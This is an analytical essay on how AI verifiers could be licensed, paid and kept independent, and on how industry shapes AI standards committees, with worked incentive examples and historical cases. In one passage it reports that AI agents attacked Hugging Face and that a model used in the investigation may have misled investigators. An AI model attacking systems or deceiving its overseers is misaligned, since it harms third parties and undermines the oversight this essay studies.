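1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring tools that disadvantage a protected group without justification.
2. Private bodies, either commercial or non-profit, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law obliges companies to buy the services of a licensed body. They choose which one and can switch.
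4. That body sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can penalise it.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licences of bodies that fall short.

In theory, licensed verifiers compete only on cost and efficiency, because the licence sets the result they must achieve. Competition should also push them to invest in better tools. A verifier that regulates self-driving cars, for example, might build software that searches a fleet's driving data for behaviour that tends to precede accidents.

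Hadfield and Clark also apply the licensing model to the risk that frontier AI models help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge license applicants on whether their testing "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not use a model in this way. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and refine that standard as it saw more of the licensees' work.

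This example leaves the hardest judgement to a small appointed group, much like the commission in SB 813. Licensing verifiers therefore still raises the question of who should sit on such a body, but it reduces the members' workload because they assess a handful of testing companies instead of writing the tests.

The model also addresses TechNet's complaint that state standards could conflict. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven bodies that check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally, some by auditing training data, some by testing the results statistically and one with panels of people. Each country licenses the bodies whose methods it trusts. A company can then pick one that is licensed in every market it wants to enter, although the targets may still differ between countries.

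### What Fathom and Anthropic propose

Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, promotes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set outcome-based safety standards, licensed organisations would compete to verify AI systems against them, and companies could opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, helped develop the idea. Companies would seek certification in a particular area of risk, such as children's safety, in exchange for some protection from lawsuits.

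Fathom argues that its model makes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter three separate entities, but the tester would also write the detailed standards. In Fathom's own description of a bill that Connecticut's legislature passed, the state sets goals while the verifiers "develop technical criteria and assess whether AI products meet those goals".

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring the largest developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The requirement would apply to companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The evaluator would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of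 control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

The evaluator would read the developer's latest risk report without redactions, test the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. Evaluators could publish any concerns, including about how the developer treated them, as long as they did not reveal trade secrets. Developers that complied could still be sued.

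Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design. Stigler's theory suggests that a large company would support costly rules that keep out smaller rivals, but these thresholds would exempt small rivals. The proposal instead suits a large developer because the evaluator starts from the developer's own report and framework. The evaluator can criticise them, but the developer still chooses how to describe its risks. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the licensed body sets the requirements, so the company has less control over them but more reason to look for a lenient body.

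### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under the other three approaches, a company that wants an easier standard has to influence a committee, a commission or a government department. When companies choose their own verifiers, a company can instead hire the one that interprets the existing standard most leniently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's first AI version, warned of a "race to the bottom" because verifiers competing for business have a reason to lower their standards. The only penalty in that version was the loss of the state's designation.

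A hypothetical example shows when the threat of losing its licence is enough to keep a verifier honest. Suppose a verifier makes $1 million a year in profit from each of its six clients. One client's model fails a safety test, and the client will move to a more lenient rival if the verifier reports the failure. Reporting it would cost the verifier $1 million a year. Passing the model would keep all six clients, but if the state found out and revoked the licence, the verifier would lose $6 million a year. Reporting the failure is more profitable only if passing the model carries a more than one in six chance (about 17%) of losing the licence.

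More generally, that chance has to be greater than the client's share of the verifier's profit.

| Number of equal clients | Profit at stake in one client | Chance of losing the licence that keeps the verifier honest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Above 5% |
| 6 | 17% | Above 17% |
| 3 | 33% | Above 33% |
| 1 | 100% | No chance is high enough |

Suppose the state rechecks one audit in ten, detects half of the lenient audits it rechecks, and always revokes the licence when it does. A lenient audit then carries a 5% chance of losing the licence, so honesty is more profitable only if the verifier has more than 20 equally valuable clients. There are few frontier developers, and several verifiers would have to share them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge a related problem, that competition between verifiers is hard to sustain when only two or three companies make a particular type of AI.

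The example assumes that the client will certainly leave, which is pessimistic. If there is only an even chance that it leaves, the figures in the last column halve. The example also assumes that the other clients stay, which is optimistic because some might avoid a verifier known for strictness. In a voluntary scheme like Fathom's, an unhappy client can also stop buying audits without finding a more lenient verifier.

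Hadfield and Clark recognise that verifiers might help their clients cheat, but argue that the state would have to watch perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies, and that verifiers would have a reason to expose rivals who win business by cheating. They also want companies to be able to switch verifiers easily, partly so that the state can revoke a licence without leaving companies without a verifier. But as long as companies choose their own verifiers, making it easier to switch also makes it easier to shop for leniency.

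Hadfield and Clark's two cautionary examples both involve weak oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work, although government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's supervision was inadequate. The Boeing case is a weaker parallel because Boeing was checking itself, whereas they want an independent body to do the checking. The rating agencies are closer to the AI proposals because securities issuers usually paid for the ratings.

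### Paying verifiers for the right thing

The government could also pay verifiers to be strict. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested this idea in a mathematical model. A verifier first decides whether to spend money on good testing, and the AI companies see its decision before choosing whether to take safety precautions.

Paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch gives them no reason to pay for good testing. Companies behave well when they face a capable verifier, so that verifier catches nobody and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay verifiers every time except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

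They also found that payments should not be too generous unless the potential harm to the public is large, because overly generous payments can lead verifiers to slow down companies whose products pose little risk. The model uses no data from real verifiers and assumes the government can discover what a verifier missed. If the government rarely can, withholding payment is a weak threat for the same reason that revoking a licence is.

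### Fathom's ambitions and METR's free credits

The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the private bodies the bill would create. Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified, and that it was one of them. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one such body. A coalition of consumer and technology groups doubted that any organisation in the United States, except perhaps the sponsor, could meet the requirements.

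Fathom, a non-profit, says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers. That addresses the concern that developers control it, but not the concern that it helped design a market in which it hoped to work. Its interest in that market does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires more than a motive. The enacted law also differs greatly from the version the committee analysed. Still, the state should be wary of taking advice on licensing criteria from a prospective licensee.

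The second case involves free model credits from a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, helped investigate. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. According to TIME, OpenAI provided the credits free. The investigators used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

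A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to do the reading.

Nothing in TNW's account suggests that the free credits made the investigators lenient, and the report that OpenAI helped pay for was embarrassing. But an investigator who cannot afford the computing depends on the company and has to stop when it stops paying, and a company can be generous after one incident and less so after the next. Public funding for this would be affordable but noticeable. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the state's AI auditor scheme would cost the state $5–10 million a year to run, so one investigation of this size would use 4–8% of that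 budget.

### What the law can do

California has written rules on independence into AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the main rules:

- An auditor cannot take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
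- It cannot evaluate its own earlier work.
- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.
- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The 12-month bar is short enough to let verifiers recruit from developers, which Hadfield and Clark consider an advantage of their model. Engineers who have built AI systems would bring their knowledge to the organisations that check those systems. The bar does not stop auditors from moving to developers, and an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods after employment, which could reduce this problem.

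The rule on impairing interests might be the strongest or the weakest of the four, depending on how the agency reads it. Since SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates, the agency is unlikely to treat ordinary fees as a conflict. However, it could treat getting a large share of income from one client as a conflict, which would directly address the problem in the constructed example. AB 1405 treats licensed accounting firms in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements.

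It is also unclear whether these rules would cover an investigation like METR's, because an inquiry into what a group of agents did may not count as an audit of a company's controls.

A more thorough solution is to take away the developer's choice of verifier. Anthropic's framework warns against "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. In the constructed example, the verifier would then lose no business by being honest, because the client could not leave, and even a small chance of losing the licence would be enough to keep it honest. Random assignment works only if audits are compulsory, though. In California, a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could decline the audit.

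Anthropic also suggests government funding, or a common fund that the industry pays into. Either would keep a verifier's income from depending on any single client. An industry fund would still leave verifiers dependent on developers as a group. Government funding avoids that problem but depends on yearly budgets, and Hadfield and Clark name underfunded oversight as a core risk of their model.

The EU has gone further by having public authorities choose the experts. According to TNW, the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts began on 1 June 2026. The panel can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. TNW points out that the arrangement does not settle who pays for the computing.

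Revoking licences is the last defence, and it may be hard to use. If only three verifiers are qualified and the law requires audits, revoking one's licence leaves its clients only two to choose from. The agency might hesitate for that reason, and the verifiers would know it. The agency could use fines more readily. In the six-client example with a 5% chance of being caught, a fine of more than $14 million on top of losing the licence would make honesty more profitable. According to Mondaq's summary, AB 1405's sanctions are removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

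The state is now moving faster than the two laws require. On 18 September 2026, Newsom brought the deadline for SB 813's designation criteria forward to 1 May 2027 by executive order, and the auditor register is also due to open that year. He also asked the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether verifiers could work on site at frontier AI companies. Verifiers would see much more on site than in a prepared set of documents, but working there would also create the kind of long, close relationship that Grabosky and Braithwaite found in agencies that were reluctant to prosecute.

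### Illinois, Congress and Virginia

Other American lawmakers have made different choices about whether to require audits and what verifiers must judge. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, Mondaq's summary and the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

| Scheme | Must developers hire a verifier? | How the state controls verifiers | What the verifier judges | Status |
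|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Compulsory registration from 2029, with an optional higher designation | Internal controls for complying with state law | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Accepted auditing standards and required disclosures | Compliance with the bill, including the developer's internal controls | Through the legislature by late May 2026, and awaiting the governor's signature on 1 July |
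| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | A federal licence | Compliance, and whether the developer's safety framework is adequate | Discussion draft, released in June 2026 |
| Virginia | Not decided | A study will consider licensing | Adherence to best practices for preventing injury and property damage | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

The Illinois bill relies on disclosure. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, and its report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest and methods. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Disclosure does not remove conflicts of interest, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can still pick one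 it expects to be lenient. But a named lead auditor has to sign the results, so that person's reputation is at stake as well as the firm's contract.

The federal draft, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, set conflict-of-interest rules, review their audit results and suspend or revoke licences. Because the center would see every verifier's results, it could notice if one never found a problem. That should raise the chance of catching leniency, which the result of the constructed example depends on.

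The federal draft also gives the verifier more discretion, because the verifier must judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, and a lenient opinion may look like an honest disagreement between experts. A verifier that only checks whether the developer followed its own framework has much less room to be lenient, since another auditor could look at the same records. Judging adequacy is more useful for public safety, but it makes it harder to detect a developer shopping for a lenient verifier. Under both the federal draft and the Illinois bill, the developer hires its own verifier.

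Virginia has ordered a study of independent verifiers before deciding whether to license them. Its legislature passed the bill by 84–14 and 40–0, and Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed it by 13 April, as Fathom (2026) announced. The law requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for independent verifiers is feasible, what it would cost, and whether there are measurable ways to determine an AI system's level of risk. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether the state could license verifiers, and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another agency could run the scheme. For licensing, the most important question is whether risk can be measured. A state can revoke a verifier's licence if the cars it approves keep crashing, but for a danger that has not yet happened, the state needs another way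 to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

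## Whether industry members change what a standard says

The four views on who should decide differ partly because of a factual disagreement about what company employees do on standards committees. Some people think they mostly supply facts the other members lack, and others think they make the text weaker. This is hard to check for AI, because only one of the standards the European Commission requested is finished and the committee's working drafts are confidential. Two older American cases are easier to study because the outcome was a number or a recorded vote.

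### Limits on chemicals in workplace air

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is, despite its name, a private association whose members mostly work for governments and universities. One of its committees publishes threshold limit values, the airborne concentrations of chemicals that nearly all workers should be able to breathe day after day without harm. In 1971 the new federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made about 400 of these values legally binding at once, much as a government might adopt a standards body's whole set of AI documents.

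In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem examined how the committee had set its values. Unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 of the about 600 substances then on the list, and for 15 of these the committee's written justification relied on nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for the correspondence and mostly failed to get it. They also found that from 1970 the committee had listed company employees as consultants, and had given those from Dow and DuPont the main responsibility for values on chemicals that their own employers made.

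These counts show how much the committee relied on companies, but they don't show that the values were too lax. A manufacturer is often the only organisation that has tested a new chemical, and it may have reported its results honestly.

Two years later, S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport's *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990) compared the values with the medical evidence. In the studies of human exposure that the committee itself had cited, they found 158 data sets that gave both an exposure and the share of people affected. At exposures at or below the committee's value, only 11 sets showed no ill effects, and 8 showed them in everyone. The values had little relation to how many people the chemicals harmed, but they closely followed the exposures measured in the studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the values reflected the exposure levels that people then thought factories could achieve.

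The committee had a reasonable defence of its procedure, since the company consultants had no vote and OSHA chose to turn into law values that ACGIH describes as guidance for trained hygienists. The defence is weaker on the substance, because whoever drafts the justification for a value largely decides which studies the voting members read, and volunteers who review hundreds of chemicals are unlikely to redo that work.

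This case comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The committee had said it aimed to protect nearly all workers, so outsiders could judge its values against that aim, and companies had actively shaped the justifications. The evidence is weakest on causation, because hygienists might have chosen achievable values without prompting, expecting employers to ignore stricter ones.

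In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits, largely by adopting ACGIH's newer values. It tightened 212 limits and added 164. Industry groups sued because they thought some of the new limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too lax. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, chemical by chemical, that workers faced a significant risk and that employers could meet the new limit. Most of the 1971 limits are therefore still in force. Critics of the ACGIH committee had good evidence, but workers ended up with older and generally laxer limits than those the committee was recommending by 1989.

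### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It doesn't have to follow their votes, but it usually does. Members have to report their financial interests, so researchers can compare members' ties with how they voted.

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter estimated how much a financial tie to the company seeking approval changed the odds that a committee member would vote in that company's favor. She used data on 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The last column of the table below converts her estimates into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

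| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (indistinguishable from no effect) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of tie. Pham-Kanter could not tell how much of the effect came from the money, because a company may choose advisers who already think well of its products. Either way, a regulator that fills a committee with advisers who have such ties gets more favourable votes.

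Excluding members with conflicts of interest changes a committee's decisions only if the votes are close. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found only a weak link between some types of conflict and how members voted, and calculated that excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome at any of them.

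An academic with grants from three AI companies could have a stronger interest in a lax audit standard than one with a grant from a single company, because the standard applies to every developer and all of them may save money if it is lax. A drug vote, by contrast, concerns a single company's product, and its competitors may gain if the committee rejects it, so a member with ties to both the company and its competitors has interests that partly cancel out. A commission on AI standards therefore can't infer from drug votes that it should prefer academics with ties to several developers over academics with ties to one.

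A company employee on a standards committee also depends much more on the company than the experts in Pham-Kanter's data did, since those experts typically had consulting fees or research grants. The FDA treats employees separately from such experts, and its drug committees usually include an industry representative who joins the discussion but cannot vote. California's SB 813 would have given its two business members full votes. The chemical limits show that withholding a vote isn't enough if the nonvoting member writes the draft, but the FDA's industry representatives don't draft the questions or the scientific review.

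### Counting the members of JTC 21

The debate about the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act has been mostly about headcounts. Corporate Europe Observatory built its list of 143 members mainly by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, and added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved. It counted 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Its published breakdown does not assign the other 29 to a group. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each.

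Self-reporting probably favoured some kinds of member over others, although the group saw no reason to think so. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have much more to gain than civil servants from advertising their seats on the committee.

Some national standards bodies publish who sits on their AI committees, which allows a partial check. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one. These committees matter because the national bodies vote on European standards. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. The standards bodies' rules require the head of a delegation to present the position the national committee has agreed, but the head still has some influence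 over how the committee reaches it.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of whether industry holds a majority among the experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, it put the number of registered experts at more than 200 and accepted that industry was still in the majority. Thirteen months later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched on 14 March 2025, the results of which are on an internal platform that only members and a few officials can open. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many experts had answered or who counted as an independent, and said it held no official statistics.

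The committee's membership may have changed in those months, but a difference in labels could explain the whole gap. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list described themselves as independents, they would make up a group of 60 with the academics and civil society members. Only 12 of the 29 remaining members would have to work for public authorities to bring the total to more than half of the 143 members. The same committee would then be 55% corporate by one method and mostly non-corporate by the other.

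A consultant's independence depends on who is paying them, and neither method identifies the payer. The consultant might be advising a hospital, representing a developer or looking for future clients.

A third count comes from Mélanie Gornet, a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris who joined the French standards body and gained access to the register of the committee's working group 4, which handles the main standard on trustworthiness. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) reports that 218 people had registered for that group, three in four of them from the private sector. Gornet defines the private sector broadly, as everyone outside governments and universities, so it includes unions, consumer groups and national standards bodies. Multinational companies, including the largest technology firms, accounted for almost a third.

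| Count | People covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 across JTC 21 | Online profiles and posts | 55% from companies or consultancies |
| Inclusiveness group's questionnaire, March 2025 | Those who answered | Members' own answers | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or independents |
| Gornet, thesis of 2025 | 218 in one working group | Official register, with employers looked up online | Three in four private, with a broad definition of private |

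CEN-CENELEC's web page *Artificial Intelligence* now puts the committee's total at over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. Even a full and accurate census would be a poor measure of influence, because most members only follow the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the drafts and at most five wrote them. Gornet also warns that the register shows who is interested, not who contributes. On the chemical committee, the influential consultants were a handful of people from two companies, who would have been a small share of any headcount.

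### What members describe

Gornet attended the meetings and interviewed 16 members between April and October 2024, including academics, consumer representatives, officials and employees of small and very large companies. Gornet and Herman first reported this fieldwork in *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), so the paper and the thesis rest on the same evidence.

Several members described how a multinational company can use its offices in many countries to join many national bodies and send a colleague from each. One member recalled presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from seven countries object within seconds, all of whom reported to the same team leader. An anonymous expert gave Corporate Europe Observatory an almost identical story, but this may well be the same person describing the same meeting, in which case the two accounts should count as one. Two more of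 Gornet's interviewees had seen similar behaviour, and Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations.

The consensus rule makes these tactics more effective. One interviewee said that a person could spend three hours on a single paragraph, and that experts who got fed up would leave. Others said that company members asked for guidance instead of requirements, tried to delete important words, and argued that the field was too immature for any metric. To illustrate the result, one academic cited an international standard that defines performance only as a "measurable result", which gives an auditor nothing to check.

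A vague clause is not always a sign of industry influence. Gornet found that some civil society members also opposed fixed thresholds, because they did not think engineers should decide how much discrimination is acceptable. They preferred to make companies document their choices, and company members often wanted much the same text for different reasons. Academic computer scientists tended to want more technical detail, and small companies often did too, since they would rather have exact instructions than pay lawyers to interpret a principle. A vague standard could therefore come from an alliance between large companies and their critics.

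Industry members defended their presence, saying that they brought knowledge nobody else had and that companies paid for much of the work. One interviewee from outside the large technology companies agreed that the committee needed their perspective. Interviews can record these views and describe particular incidents, but they cannot show how often the tactics succeed. Most of the accusations also come from people who lost arguments to the companies they accuse.

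The best-documented dispute is over quality management. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the European committee's editor for quality management. Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covered an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. They also objected to its idea of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and this led to a separate European standard, EN 18286.

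The large companies therefore failed to get the text they wanted on the one subject where the outcome is known. Three things worked against them: other members noticed the problem, those members could check the text against the law, and the Commission could refuse to cite the standard. But Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, and delay can greatly benefit a company that would have to comply with the standard.

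Better evidence that commercial interests slow standards down comes from another field. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. It linked a slowdown in the group's work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over money that arose as the internet became commercial. Companies that have each invested in a different technology will argue for longer about which one to standardise, even when they all act in good faith.

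### Whether other seats offset industry

The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be missing from standards work: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies, and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) for environmental groups. The grant figures in the table come from the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, and the grants are not only for AI work.

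| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | €1.65 million | Convenes working group 2, which covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group, co-chair of the inclusiveness group, and a task force on AI and consumers since April 2025 |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
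| ETUC | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and takes part in several working groups |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year. The unions get less than a tenth of that. If one expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, which is only a rough guess, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to follow every European standard that affects workers.

SBS holds the most powerful post in the table, convenor of working group 2, which wrote the only finished standard. A convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. SBS's role is good evidence that large companies do not control every position. But SBS represents businesses, many of which the AI Act will regulate. Small companies may resist a standard that only a multinational could afford to follow, and they may also resist one that protects the public at their expense.

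The inclusiveness group helps outsiders learn what is going on and when to comment, but it doesn't write the standards. SBS and ETUC started it in January 2023. It meets monthly, and a few industry representatives and the Commission also take part. It publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and it also ran the questionnaire on membership and proposed ways to make the committee more open.

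None of the four organisations can vote, and they have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC's work, which JTC 21 sometimes uses as a starting point. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards on the committee's 2024 dashboard were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC ones. A consumer expert who joins only at the European stage may therefore arrive after ISO and IEC have made the main choices.

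The Commission, citing its own evaluation of June 2025, says that EU funding mostly covers the four organisations' costs. The evaluation also lists difficulties they still face, including the time standards take, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills. EU grants do not seem to have been enough for new subjects such as AI. According to the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, foundation money helped ANEC recruit the expert who represented it while JTC 21 was being set up.

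People outside these four organisations have a harder time, and Gornet's interviews explain why:

- **Time.** Standards bodies do not pay the experts who write standards. A large company can assign an employee to the work full time, while academics told Gornet that they did it on top of teaching and research.
- **Cost.** Membership fees are less of a problem than they sound, because academics and small businesses are exempt. Travel is the bigger expense, and university budgets rarely cover it.
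- **Recognition.** Standards do not name their authors, so the work adds nothing to a publication record. One interviewee thought it was putting an academic career at risk.
- **Skill.** Newcomers need to understand the technology, the law and the committee's procedures. Even computer scientists who had written much of a standard told Gornet they did not feel qualified, because meetings were more about strategy than engineering.

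*Generative AI and international standardization* also argues that full-time standards experts know how to use the process and can more easily advance their employer's agenda. An expert from one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

The small drafting groups of October 2025 probably made this worse, because CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to fill them with experts who were "already active". That was a sensible way to meet a deadline, but such experts are disproportionately people whose employers pay them to take part. An academic or campaigner with a few hours a month was more likely to see the text only when it came back for final comments.

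Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the stricter rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this, saying it would keep AI providers off the committee and deprive it of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to an outright ban, but the Commission could ask for a limit on how many members of a drafting group work for AI providers, so that the group could still draw on their knowledge.

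The evidence suggests that members from outside industry have some effect on what a standard says. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the drafting groups made a difference, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that. Their influence seems to depend on having time to draft, not just a seat. This also limits what Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartite bargaining could achieve in a standards committee, since a group that cannot keep up with the drafts cannot tell when a company has weakened one.

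### Paying for contributions that change a decision

California already has a system for paying public participants in one kind of technical proceeding. When its Public Utilities Commission decides what an electricity or gas company may charge, consumer groups can take part as parties, question the company's witnesses and hire their own experts. They can then claim their reasonable costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. The utility pays the award and recovers it through customers' bills.

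To qualify for payment, a group must show that taking part unpaid would cause it significant financial hardship. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted, at least in part, a factual claim, legal argument or recommendation the group put forward. The group explains in its claim what it argued and where the decision reflects it, and the commission publishes a ruling on whether it agrees.

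This differs from the EU's grants in ways that matter for AI standards:

| | EU grants for standards work | California's utility cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | One organisation for each of four interests | Any qualifying customer or group representing customers |
| When the money arrives | During the year's work | After the decision |
| What the group must show | That it carried out the funded activities | That it influenced the decision |
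| Who pays | EU budget | Utility customers |

The Californian scheme pays for the hours a case needs, so a group can hire an expert on a subject it has never worked on before. It also gives the group a reason to concentrate on arguments that could succeed. Its main weakness is that the group has to cover its costs until the decision, which could take years for a standard. The group may also get nothing for opposing a bad decision that the commission adopts anyway, which may be when the public most needs an opponent. A commission on AI standards could reduce both problems by paying part of the cost in advance and counting a well-argued written dissent as a contribution.

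Funding could not come from customers' bills. An obvious source is a fee on the companies whose systems the standards cover, which the state would collect so that no company chooses which group gets the money. The fee would have been awkward under SB 813, because its standards were voluntary and a company could have avoided paying by ignoring them.

The scheme also produces a public record of who changed what in a decision. Each claim links a participant's argument to a passage in the decision, and the commission has to confirm or reject the link. No similar record exists for European AI standards.

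### What study would settle the question

Such a record can be built after the fact. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared the changes requested in almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final versions. The agencies appeared to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. This does not prove capture, because business comments may have contained better information. But the comparison measures whether a text changed and towards whose requests, which none of the evidence on JTC 21 does.

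A similar study of a standards committee could work like this:

1. Collect every draft of a standard, along with the comments and proposed changes that members submitted to it.
2. Record who employs each person who made a proposal and, for consultants, which client paid for the work.
3. Ask reviewers who don't know where a proposal came from to judge whether it would make the standard stricter, laxer or merely clearer.
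4. Check which proposals the committee adopted in the next draft.
5. Give the first and final versions to auditors and see whether they would fail the same AI systems under both.

Step 5 matters most for the public, because a committee can change hundreds of words without changing who passes. Step 3 separates an engineer's useful corrections from attempts to weaken a requirement, although the reviewers would sometimes disagree.

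Counts of adopted proposals could mislead. Suppose company members make 400 proposals and the committee adopts 100, while civil society members make 40 and it adopts 20. Civil society's proposals succeed twice as often, but companies account for 100 of the 120 changes. A defender of the process could cite the first figure, and a critic the second. If nearly all of the companies' changes corrected technical errors but a handful removed the only measurable test in the document, neither figure would be much use without the auditors' results.

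Even this study would miss some influence. Members may not propose a strict test if they expect a company to block it, and a committee that starts from an industry draft may never consider an alternative. Researchers could partly address this by comparing committees. If an AI commission gave two working groups the same task, with company members as drafters in one and only as witnesses in the other, differences between the drafts would be strong evidence of company influence. The commission could then use the better parts of both. Two groups would cost more than one, but a state could try this on one or two subjects before settling its procedures.

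An easier first step is possible now because ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both finished and cover similar ground. Industry had more influence over ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors could apply both standards to the same company and list the failings they find under only one. This would show what the European process added, but it could not separate the effect of civil society members from that of the AI Act or the Commission's officials.

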